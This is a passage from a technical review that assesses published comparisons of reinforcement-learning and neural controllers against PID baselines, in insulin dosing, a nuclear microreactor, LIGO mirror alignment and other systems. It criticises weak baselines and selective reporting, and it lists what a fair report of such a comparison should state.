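*Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation* (Liu, Zhang and Zhou, 2025) presents a controller that uses reinforcement learning to choose a dose, forecasts the next 30 minutes of glucose with a neural network, and reduces the dose if the forecast looks dangerous. On virtual adults in the same simulator, it kept glucose in range 83.8% of the time, compared with 77.6% for PID. Glucose was below 70 mg/dL 8.8% of the time, compared with 21.8% for PID.

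The PID controller used by Liu and colleagues was badly set up, since it left adult glucose below 70 mg/dL for more than five hours a day. They do not describe how they tuned it. The controller's target was about 120 mg/dL, but glucose averaged 98.5 and was above 180 less than 1% of the time, so it was clearly giving too much insulin. Emerson and colleagues searched for the best gains for each patient, and the adults in their study spent almost no time below 70 under PID, though that study used different meals and automatic boluses.

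The meal setup also favoured the new controller. Every virtual adult ate the same four meals at the same times each day. The new controller received carbohydrate estimates and gave a dose before scheduled or predicted meals, and the paper describes nothing similar for PID. Even with that help, its 8.8% is more than twice the 4% that clinical guidance allows.

Some of the reported figures also make the method look better than the full results do. The abstract gives 87.9% time in range, which is the average of the three patients listed individually. The average for the whole group is 83.8%. In a test on a patient the controller had not trained on, the paper compares the new controller's 88.9% with 75.1% for PID, but the PID figure belongs to a different patient. PID achieved 89.3% for the patient tested. The new controller's advantage for that patient was in time below 70, which was 3.8% compared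 with 10.0% for PID.

#### A trial in people

A neural network has also dosed insulin in people. In a small randomised crossover trial published in 2024, researchers at the University of Virginia tested a network trained to imitate their own MPC algorithm. Adults with type 1 diabetes used each controller under supervision for less than a day and spent nearly the same time in range with both. The trial compared the network with the controller it had copied, so it showed that a network can replace an MPC with far less computation. It was not designed to show that learning improves on MPC or PID.

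### Load-following in a microreactor

*Nuclear Microreactor Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Tunkle, Abdulraheem and colleagues, 2025) simulates the Holos-Quad, a 22-megawatt gas-cooled reactor that would fit in a shipping container. Eight rotating drums surround the core, each with a neutron absorber along one side. Turning the absorbers away from the core raises the power. Once a second, the controller sets how fast the drums turn, up to 0.5° per second, to follow a changing power demand. Unlike the language-model reactor study, this one gives the PID controller real feedback.

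The PID controller and the network were tuned on equal terms, using the same 200-second power profile and essentially the same objective. For the PID controller, two optimisers searched for the gains that minimised the total absolute error, and both returned Kp = 0.078, Ki = 0 and Kd = 0.3.

An integral gain of zero looks odd for a controller that has to remove steady errors, but the drums supply the integration. The controller commands the speed, so the drum angle θ is the accumulated command:

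θ = θ₀ + Kp·∫e dt + Kd·e

Here θ₀ is the starting angle. In terms of drum angle, this is a PI controller with an integral gain of 0.078 and a proportional gain of 0.3.

Both controllers received the measured power and the next target, but the network also received the previous power and the drum angle θ. The angle matters because the effect of turning a drum by one degree is proportional to sin θ, so it is twice as large at 90° as at 30°. Tunkle and colleagues write that a PID controller is "unequipped to consider" the drum position. A gain schedule that divides the PID command by sin θ would account for it, with some limit near 0° and 180°, where sin θ approaches zero.

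They tested both controllers on three new profiles. The errors are averages, as a percentage of full power:

| Power profile | PID error | RL error |
|---|---|---|
| 200 s, with more extreme ramps than in training | 0.37 | 0.15 |
| 200 s, going down to 30% power | 0.60 | 0.23 |
| 20,000 s, with slow and sharp ramps | 0.0064 | 0.26 |

In the short tests, the RL controller's error was about 60% lower than the PID controller's, with almost the same total drum movement. In the long test, its error was about 40 times that of PID. Over hours, the reactor builds up xenon, a fission product that absorbs neutrons, and the drums have to keep moving to compensate. The PID controller makes this correction by integration through the drum angle. The RL controller had learned no equivalent, so it drifted off target whenever the demand stayed constant.

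Tunkle and colleagues point out that the network's error stayed within 1%, which they consider acceptable, and that PID still had the largest momentary error. They trained only on short profiles because they wanted to show that RL generalises from them. But the PID controller, tuned on the same 200 seconds, generalised much better.

The noise test is the least fair part of the study because the PID law that Tunkle and colleagues state has no derivative filter, which almost any industrial PID controller would include. They added random noise to the power measurement, with a standard deviation of up to 5% of full power, and ran each controller 50 times at each noise level. As the noise increased, RL had lower errors than PID and moved the drums less.

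Without a filter, noise in the power readings can push the PID command to the drums' speed limit. Suppose the true power is on target and each reading has independent noise with standard deviation σ. The PID command is then 0.378 times the latest noise value minus 0.3 times the one before, which has a standard deviation of 0.48σ. At σ = 2%, that is nearly 1° per second, about twice the speed limit, and about 60% of commands would hit the limit. The proportional term alone would produce only 0.16° per second. Averaging the last five readings before differentiating would cut the derivative term's noise by a factor of five but add about two seconds of lag.

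The tuning profile had no noise, so the optimisation did not penalise a large derivative gain. The network was also trained without measurement noise, but only the PID controller lacked a standard component for handling it. Tunkle and colleagues acknowledge that practical controllers would probably use filtered measurements, and leave testing with them to future work.

They also trained a controller that moves each of the eight drums separately, which could eventually balance the power across the core. Its error in the first short test was 0.39%, about the same as PID's. When one drum was stuck, the controller compensated by moving the other seven further, all in step. A single PID command sent to the seven working drums would do the same, but they did not test this.

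Tunkle and colleagues describe PID as primarily a reference point. They expect MPC to do better than PID but consider MPC too slow for detailed reactor models. The University of Michigan's press announcement, *Reinforcement learning for nuclear microreactor control*, makes the stronger claim that the learned approach "outcompetes the industry standard", but does not mention the long test. In the published results, RL follows sharp changes better than a PID controller without a gain schedule, while PID holds a steady power much better than RL.

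### Mirror control at a gravitational-wave detector

The LIGO observatories detect gravitational waves by using a laser to measure tiny changes in the distance between mirrors. Even the strongest waves move a mirror by only about 10⁻¹⁹ metres, while ground vibration and tides are about 13 orders of magnitude larger. The laser light is also powerful enough to push the mirrors out of alignment, and it makes some of their motions unstable. Feedback loops hold the mirrors at the right angle. A failure in one of these loops would waste valuable observing time but would not endanger anyone, so the control is high-stakes but not safety-critical in the way an insulin pump's is.

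In *Improving cosmological reach of a gravitational wave observatory using Deep Loop Shaping*, Buchli, Tracey and colleagues (2025) replaced the controller of the most difficult alignment loop at LIGO Livingston with a neural network. The existing controller is linear, and engineers designed it mainly by hand.

#### The trade-off between frequency bands

Below about 3 Hz, the controller has to act strongly to counter ground motion. Between 10 and 30 Hz, the angle sensor reads almost nothing but its own noise, and anything the controller does shakes the mirror and can hide a gravitational wave. Without that disturbance, LIGO could use this band to detect heavier black holes and give earlier warning of colliding neutron stars. Ideally, the controller's output would fall from strong at 3 Hz to zero at 10 Hz.

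A linear controller cannot make that change for free. A steep drop in gain delays the signals that pass through the controller, which uses up phase margin. The cost also appears in a rule that Hendrik Bode discovered in the 1940s. Let S be the factor by which feedback multiplies a disturbance at frequency ω. If the loop's gain falls off fast enough at high frequencies, then

∫₀^∞ ln|S(iω)| dω = π·(p₁ + p₂ + …),

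where each p is the growth rate of a motion that would run away without control. The right-hand side is zero for a stable plant and positive for an unstable one. Whatever a controller gains by suppressing disturbances in one band, it has to pay back by amplifying them in another.

With a stable plant, a controller that cuts all disturbances below 3 Hz to a tenth and has no effect above 10 Hz must amplify those in between by an average factor of 2.7. If it must have no effect above 8 Hz, the factor rises to 4. The tradeoff is worse for LIGO's mirrors because their motion is unstable.

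#### Rewards for each frequency band

In a method they call Deep Loop Shaping, Buchli and colleagues trained a network with RL in a simulation of the mirror, based on measurements of the real one. Filters split the simulated signals into bands, including the slow alignment error, the control action between 8 and 30 Hz, and the control action above 40 Hz. They scored each band between 0 and 1 and multiplied the scores to get the reward, so the reward is low unless the network does well in every band. During training, they varied the frequency of the unstable motion by up to 20% and the strength of the ground vibration by up to a factor of five.

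The network took over the incumbent's sensor signal and actuator, so neither side had extra measurements. The engineers ran it on the real observatory and compared it with the linear controller's performance just beforehand. The figures are root-mean-square values in "counts", the control system's internal unit:

| Test in 2024 | Time under network control | Control action at 10–30 Hz, linear / network | Alignment error, linear / network |
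|---|---|---|---|
| August, another version of the network | 55 minutes | 0.68 / 0.16 | 11.3 / 33.5 |
| 5 December | 12.5 minutes | 0.79 / 0.025 | 11.3 / 33 |

In December, the network reduced the control noise in the target band more than 30-fold, and by up to 100-fold in parts of it. That put the noise well below the limit set by quantum effects, so this loop no longer limits the observatory's sensitivity. Other noise sources still limit it, and the test did not improve the observatory's overall sensitivity.

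The alignment error, however, almost tripled. Buchli and colleagues describe the network's control below 3 Hz as similar to the existing controller's, and the mirror stayed under control. But some of the noise reduction may come from allowing looser alignment, which a linear controller could also do. Above about 5 Hz, the network's output was also less steady over time than the existing controller's, with bursts that are too weak to matter now. Buchli and colleagues say these bursts could interfere with searches for gravitational waves if the detector became more sensitive.

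The tests in April, August and December totalled well over an hour. If the network never lost control in that time, the data support an upper limit of nearly three failures per hour. This much testing is enough to demonstrate the noise reduction, which is visible within minutes, but not to show that the network could run for months.

*Science* published the paper by Buchli and colleagues in September 2025 and corrected it on 24 October. According to the publication record, the correction restored a missing reference, fixed the date of the experiment and removed a duplicated affiliation. The record lists no changes to the results.

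#### A linear controller designed for the same goal

Buchli and colleagues designed new linear controllers for the same goal, but tested them only in simulation. They used convex optimisation, which reliably finds the best solution within its constraints, to minimise a combination of alignment error and control action between 10 and 30 Hz. The constraints limited actuator effort and required a stability margin, a steep drop in gain by 8 Hz, and tolerance of a 20% shift in the unstable motion.

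The main text says that these linear controllers had "similar predicted performance" to the network, but the supplement says that the network outperformed every one that used a similar length of past data. Either way, linear control seems able to achieve most of the 30-fold improvement over the existing controller, at least in simulation.

The team says it did not install the linear designs because the optimised controllers are unstable when disconnected from the plant and react violently to sudden disturbances. In simulation, the network responded to the same disturbance much more gently, partly because its output layer is limited to a fixed range. The linear designs also worked alongside a separate stabilising controller, while the network had to stabilise the mirror alone.

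These are good reasons not to put those particular controllers on an observatory, but they do not rule out all linear controllers. A limit on the peak response to a given disturbance is also a convex constraint, so the designers could have added one and measured the resulting loss of performance. Buchli and colleagues acknowledge that the robustness constraint was stricter than necessary, so better linear controllers may exist.

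### Improving on current practice without settling the need for learning

Of these studies, only the LIGO tests compared a network with the controller already in service on the real plant. They are direct evidence that the network outperforms that controller in the frequency band that matters most to the observatory, although it makes alignment somewhat worse. The operators need to know whether a linear controller could have done the same only if the network proves hard to maintain or approve.

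The other studies are weaker evidence about current practice because their PID controllers were simpler than the ones in service. The simulated pumps had no correction for active insulin, and the simulated reactor controller had no derivative filter or gain schedule. A network that beats these simpler controllers could still do worse than the ones in service. The wheeled-loader study avoided this problem by running its PID controllers on the machine itself, but it did not establish that any of them was the one normally used.

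Outperforming the controller in service does not show that the improvement required learning, even if the baseline copies that controller perfectly. LIGO's engineers had already designed their controller to keep its noise in the observation band below the other limiting sources. Classical optimal control had brought only modest improvements over the years, and Buchli and colleagues write that progress with traditional methods had plateaued. That history counts in favour of learning, but the new convex designs came close to the network in simulation, so the incumbent's performance does not show how well a linear controller can do.

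Anyone deciding whether to develop a learned controller for the next plant needs to know how much of the improvement a redesigned classical controller would also bring. They can test this directly by redesigning the existing controller for the new objective, then alternating between the old controller, the redesigned one and the neural network on the same hardware. Buchli and colleagues rehearsed their method on a 40-metre prototype interferometer at Caltech, where a failed experiment does little harm. A redesigned linear controller could be tried there too.

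## How comparisons are reported

Readers can check a claim that a neural controller outperformed PID only if the paper includes the PID tuning method, the measurements available to each controller and the number of test runs. Papers vary widely in how much of this they include.

### Eight comparisons from recent papers

The table below lists eight comparisons that papers from 2026 either made or cited. Three come from papers that describe their own tests. *CycleRL* (2026) used a self-balancing bicycle, *Robust PIDNet Control of a Dual-Actuator Thrust Vectoring Platform* (2026) used a laboratory rig that steers thrust, and Garcés and colleagues simulated cyberattacks.

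The other five are second-hand summaries, the form in which many engineers first see such results. Three come from two surveys, Anzalone (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics*, and *Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy* (2026). The last two describe earlier results on underwater vehicles and appear in *CORL-AUV* (2026) and *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* (2026).

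These works come from the top results of keyword searches on a preprint server and from a few direct leads, so they are not a random sample. One search was for reinforcement learning that "outperforms" PID, so the selection leans towards reported wins over PID.

| Task | Classical baseline | Test | Reported result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a bicycle | PID; linear-quadratic regulator | Simulation, 10,000 episodes | Success in 99.9%; PID 76.5% | *CycleRL* |
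| Steering thrust | PID with anti-windup | Laboratory hardware | Worst steady error 0.072 cm; PID 0.121 cm | *Robust PIDNet Control of a Dual-Actuator Thrust Vectoring Platform* |
| Simple plant under cyberattack | PID, MPC, adaptive control | Simulation | Learned tuners had the lowest mean errors | Garcés and colleagues |
| Pointing a small satellite | Onboard PD | In orbit, 7 trials | Within 1° in 7 of 7; PD in 3 of 7 | *Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy* |
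| Choosing which particle collisions to record | PID | Recorded collider data | Event rate within its band 99% of the time; PID 43% | Anzalone |
| Correcting a particle beam's oscillation frequency | PI | Simulation | Fewer steps to correct | Anzalone |
| Positioning an underwater vehicle | PID | In water | 39% less energy | *CORL-AUV* |
| Steering an underwater vehicle along a path | PID | With water currents | Up to two-thirds less error | *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* |

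### Percentages and ratios without absolute values

*CORL-AUV* reports its 39% energy saving without a figure in watts or joules. Suppose the thrusters draw 20 W and the vehicle's computers and sensors draw another 60 W. Cutting thruster power by 39% would then save 7.8 W, about 10% of the total. If the thrusters drew 200 W, the same percentage cut would save 30% of the total. Readers also need the position error, because a controller can save energy by letting the vehicle drift further from its target.

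A reduction of "up to two-thirds" describes the best case. *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* reports that the reduction came after researchers gave the network a memory and a learnable parameter for guidance, the layer that turns a path into a heading to steer. Classical guidance methods also have adaptive settings, so the PID controller might have achieved part of the gain with them.

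The thrust-vectoring study gives absolute errors, which makes its result much easier to interpret. The worst steady error was 0.121 cm with PID, 0.080 cm with the new controller's learning switched off, and 0.072 cm with learning on. The error with learning on was 40% lower than with PID, but that percentage alone would not show that about five-sixths of the improvement came without online learning. The paper describes the contribution of learning as "modest in absolute laboratory units".

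The same study reports that tuning the PID controller and a second baseline, a super-twisting algorithm, led to several driver failures because the actuators stayed at their limits too long. The researchers take this as evidence for their controller, which bounds its commands. But a lower limit on the baselines' commands would have offered similar protection. Without one, anyone tuning the gains had a good reason to stop early to avoid more failures.

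A ratio can even reward poor performance. Garcés and colleagues score recovery from an attack as

adaptive capacity = 1 − (squared error after recovery)/(squared error before the attack),

limited to the range from 0 to 1. A controller with a mean squared error of 0.01 both before and after the attack has recovered completely, yet it scores 0. Another whose error falls from 0.10 to 0.02 scores 0.8, although it ends with twice the error of the first. The paper describes intermediate scores as partial recovery, with the error still above its earlier level. Under the formula, any score above 0 means that the error has fallen below that level.

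### Headline results that depend on one baseline or a few trials

*CycleRL* compares its learned controller with a linear-quadratic regulator as well as with PID. The learned controller failed in 0.1% of episodes, the regulator in 6.8% and PID in 23.5%. The improvement is smaller over the regulator than over PID, but still large. The paper also lists the regulator's cost weights, which helps others rebuild it.

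In the particle-collision study, the controller adjusts a threshold that determines which events the detector records, trying to keep the rate of unwanted background events within a tolerance band. The 99% figure, compared with 43% for PID, comes from one of two triggers, the systems that select events. On the other trigger, the best learned controller kept the rate in its band 69% of the time, compared with 41% for PID. Anzalone also reports that on the first trigger, the share of one type of Higgs-boson event that the system kept fell by about two percentage points while the rate was in its band. Reporting only the 99% and 43% figures would leave out both the second trigger's results and this drop.

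The satellite result comes from seven trials per controller. If the two controllers were equally reliable, a difference this large would occur by chance about 7% of the time. A controller that succeeded in all seven trials could still have a true failure rate of up to about 35%. The researchers presented the PD controller's result only as context, which is appropriate for so few trials.

Some comparisons show a controller's performance with only one plotted run. Kazemikia's review of electric-motor control, discussed below, reproduces a speed trace and an error trace from a study comparing a neural network with a PI controller. The review describes the network's tracking as superior but gives no error values. A trace can reveal oscillation or slow drift that an average hides, but not how often either happens.

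### Two papers item by item

Gu and colleagues' study of the Industrial Benchmark, described earlier, reports far more about its baseline than the cyberattack study does:

| Item | Gu and colleagues | Garcés and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| PID baseline | PI, moving one of three controls | PID, with no further details |
| Tuning | 100 pairs of gains, scored on the RL reward | Not described |
| Inputs to the network | 180 values | Output, setpoint, error, last command, present gains, time within the episode |
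| Training runs | 50 per algorithm | Not stated |
| Test runs | One 200-step episode per trained agent | Not stated |
| Disturbances | None described | Noise, lost data, delay, drift, frozen readings |
| Stability margins | None | None |
| Setting | Simulation | Simulation |
| Headline claim | A retuned PI controller matches the best agent | Learned tuners have the lowest mean error and variability |

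Gu and colleagues give enough detail to show why their first baseline lost and how the retuned one caught up. But they call the scores of the retuned controller and the best agent "statistically identical" without reporting a statistical test.

In the cyberattack study, the network receives the time elapsed in the episode, which could give it an unrealistic advantage. The simulated sensor starts to drift at a prescribed time step, so the network could learn when the drift starts. A controller in continuous service would not have this input, and neither does an ordinary PID controller. Readers can spot this possible advantage only because Garcés and colleagues list every input.

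They also trained tuners for PID and MPC using two algorithms and four rewards, for a total of 16 combinations. They chose two for the final comparison based on their results. The written discussion of that comparison mentions an adaptive controller and one based on another modelling method, but not the plain PID controller. The average errors appear only in a chart.

Missing tuning details are not unusual. The 2025 insulin study with the poorly tuned PID controller omits them, as does the wheeled-loader test in which RL had its largest lead. In the loader's production test, however, Roullier and colleagues used the same path-following controller and reference path for every run, so differences in those could not explain the results.

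### What reviews find about baselines

Anzalone has the most useful count, although it covers much more than PID. The survey's table lists 50 applications of RL in high-energy physics that report empirical results:

| Comparison in the study | Number |
|---|---|
| Traditional method: RL better | 16 |
| Traditional method: comparable or complementary | 6 |
| Traditional method: RL worse | 1 |
| Traditional method: mixed | 1 |
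| Only human operators, random sampling or other RL agents | 11 |
| Only a reference design or known solution | 2 |
| None | 13 |

RL outperformed the traditional baseline in two-thirds of the studies that included one, but these were only about a third of all 50 studies. The other studies might have favoured either side if they had made the comparison. Anzalone asks for comparisons that give each method the same budget of machine interactions or simulator calls and are repeated over several random seeds.

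Such a count can also leave out a learned controller's weaknesses. The beam-frequency study counts as a win for the network because the network needed fewer steps than the PI controller. Elsewhere in the survey, Anzalone notes that a trained agent was still making corrections when episodes ended, but the PI controller's corrections settled near zero.

*Reinforcement Learning for Motor Control* (Kazemikia, 2024) gives no count of baselines, but it notes that one study of electric motors compared a robust RL method only with standard RL. Kazemikia suggests adding a standalone PID controller to the comparison. Without one, the study can show that the robust method improves on standard RL, but not that either is worth using in place of PID.

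Kazemikia also groups PI control with MPC as a method that relies on an accurate model of the motor. Garcés and colleagues describe PID as requiring no knowledge of the model. The second description is closer to practice, because a model can help with tuning but a PID controller does not use one while it runs.

*A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) finds a persistent gap between success in simulation and industrial use, and describes many approaches that add reinforcement learning to a PID controller instead of replacing it. In one real deployment, a neural network learned from the records of a PID controller that regulated the acidity of an algae reactor, then adjusted itself daily on the plant.

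Agyei and colleagues list the metrics used in eight earlier studies, most of them on process control. The most common are tracking error, settling time and average reward or cost. None of the eight entries includes a stability margin or a separate measure of actuator effort. A comparison that omits these measures cannot show how the controllers differ on them, even if the baseline is strong and well tuned.

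According to *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control*, papers on underwater vehicles rarely report a classical baseline built from the same vehicle model that was used to train the network, and they tend to test the network in that same model. The quadrotor survey by Kunapuli and colleagues similarly found classical controllers whose gains had not been optimised for the objective used to score them.

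### How much room the baseline leaves

*When does deep reinforcement learning pay off in HVAC supervisory control?* (Zhao, Gammulle and Fernando, 2026) calls baselines in research on heating, ventilation and air conditioning (HVAC) control "often weak". Many studies compare reinforcement learning with a fixed setpoint instead of the rules an experienced engineer would use, and few calculate the best achievable result.

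They supplied both for most of four simulated cooling tasks. The baselines were rules for choosing setpoints and schedules, not PID loops, but the method would work for either. In the table, savings are relative to a fixed setpoint or, in the last row, to a plant without storage:

| Task | Best rule | RL | Near-optimal reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling a building before peak prices | 12.0% | 5.6% | not calculated |
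| Choosing condenser-water temperature and number of chillers | 1.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Choosing chilled-water temperature | −0.05% | 0.18% | 0.18% |
| Using a chilled-water store | 6.3% | 7.8% | 17.4% |

In the first task, comparing RL only with the fixed setpoint would have shown a 5.6% cost saving, but a hand-tuned rule saved more than twice as much. In the second and third tasks, RL did about as well as the reference, but there was little room for any controller to improve. Only the store had substantial room for improvement, and RL achieved a small part of that improvement.

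The fourth result also depends on the training seed. Zhao and colleagues report in their abstract that the agent outperformed both rules, with a saving of 7.8%. A second training run saved 4.0%, less than the better rule did. Their results table includes both figures, so readers can see that the claim holds for only one of the two runs.

*Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (2026) follows another good practice by giving its rule-based baseline the same measurements, action limits and comfort range as the RL agents. Tuning was probably less even, since an optimiser chose the RL settings while the rule followed an earlier study.

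### Reasons for choosing a simple PID baseline

Authors usually justify a PID baseline by how common it is. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) attributes PID's popularity to its simplicity, robustness, low cost and satisfactory performance across many applications. These are good reasons to include PID in a comparison, but they don't justify testing it with default gains or without filters. PID's reputation comes from controllers that engineers had configured.

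Garcés and colleagues write that PID gives reliable feedback under nominal conditions, but their experiment tests controllers under attack. An engineer who expected frozen or drifting sensors would add checks that reject bad readings, hold the last safe command or switch to another sensor. A plain PID controller is a reasonable baseline for such a test, but beating it does not show that learning is the best defence.

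*CycleRL* calls PID and the linear-quadratic regulator canonical for self-balancing systems and notes that, like its own method, they need only limited identification of the plant. This is a stronger justification because it matches the baselines to a practical constraint. It is enough to support the claim that the network works better than other controllers an engineer could set up with the same limited knowledge, but not a claim about the best controller for a bicycle whose dynamics are well known.

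Reproducibility is another sound reason for choosing a baseline, if the complete controller is published. *The Smart Buildings Challenge* (2026), a competition in building control, supplies four hand-written controllers that participants can rerun, with their scores on the public training scenarios. The description matters because the controller named "PID" uses proportional control, a loose label like the one in the language-model reactor study. The best baseline varies by scenario. A PID version with extra water control scores highest in some scenarios, and a fixed setpoint scores highest in hot, humid weather. A paper that used only one of them could make the same network look strong in one climate and weak in another.

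Despite these reasons, the baseline still needs tuning. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends giving a strong baseline at least as much care and computing as the proposed method, and stating the budget. In its example, every algorithm gets 30 validation runs across three scenarios, then runs with fixed settings on five held-out seeds. *Predictive reinforcement learning based adaptive PID controller* (2025) gives each algorithm 500,000 training iterations, a simpler condition that is clear and easy to check. However, equal iterations make a comparison fair only between methods that learn in similar ways. For a PID controller with fixed gains, readers need to know how many sets of gains the authors tried.

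### Rewriting a headline claim

Garcés and colleagues conclude that their learned tuners for MPC and PID have the lowest mean error and the tightest variability, "confirming their strong noise rejection". A version limited to what the experiment showed would be:

In simulations of a first-order plant with noisy, delayed, drifting and frozen measurements, two learned tuners had lower mean errors and less variability than benchmark controllers. The two tuners had been selected from 16 combinations based on their earlier results, and the benchmark controllers' tuning was not specified.

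The new version names the plant and the setting, so readers won't mistake it for a result on industrial equipment. It also states that the two tuners were the best of a larger group. It leaves out the conclusion about noise because the tests combined noise with other faults and cannot show how much of the advantage came from handling each one. If the authors tuned the benchmarks carefully, adding the tuning method and budget would make the claim stronger.

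### What a report should state

To judge a comparison between a neural controller and PID, a reader needs:

- the complete PID law, including its gains, sampling time, filters, command limits, anti-windup and any gain schedule
- how the authors tuned each controller, for which objective and with how many trials
- the measurements, advance information and actuators available to each controller
- the number of training runs, including failures, and how the authors chose the network they tested
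- the number of test runs, how the authors drew the conditions, and whether both controllers faced the same ones
- errors, actuator movement and violations of safety limits in physical units, with their spread and worst values
- the size of each disturbance or fault, and the stability margins or the largest changes in gain and delay that each loop tolerated
- which results come from simulation and which from hardware, with the known differences between the two
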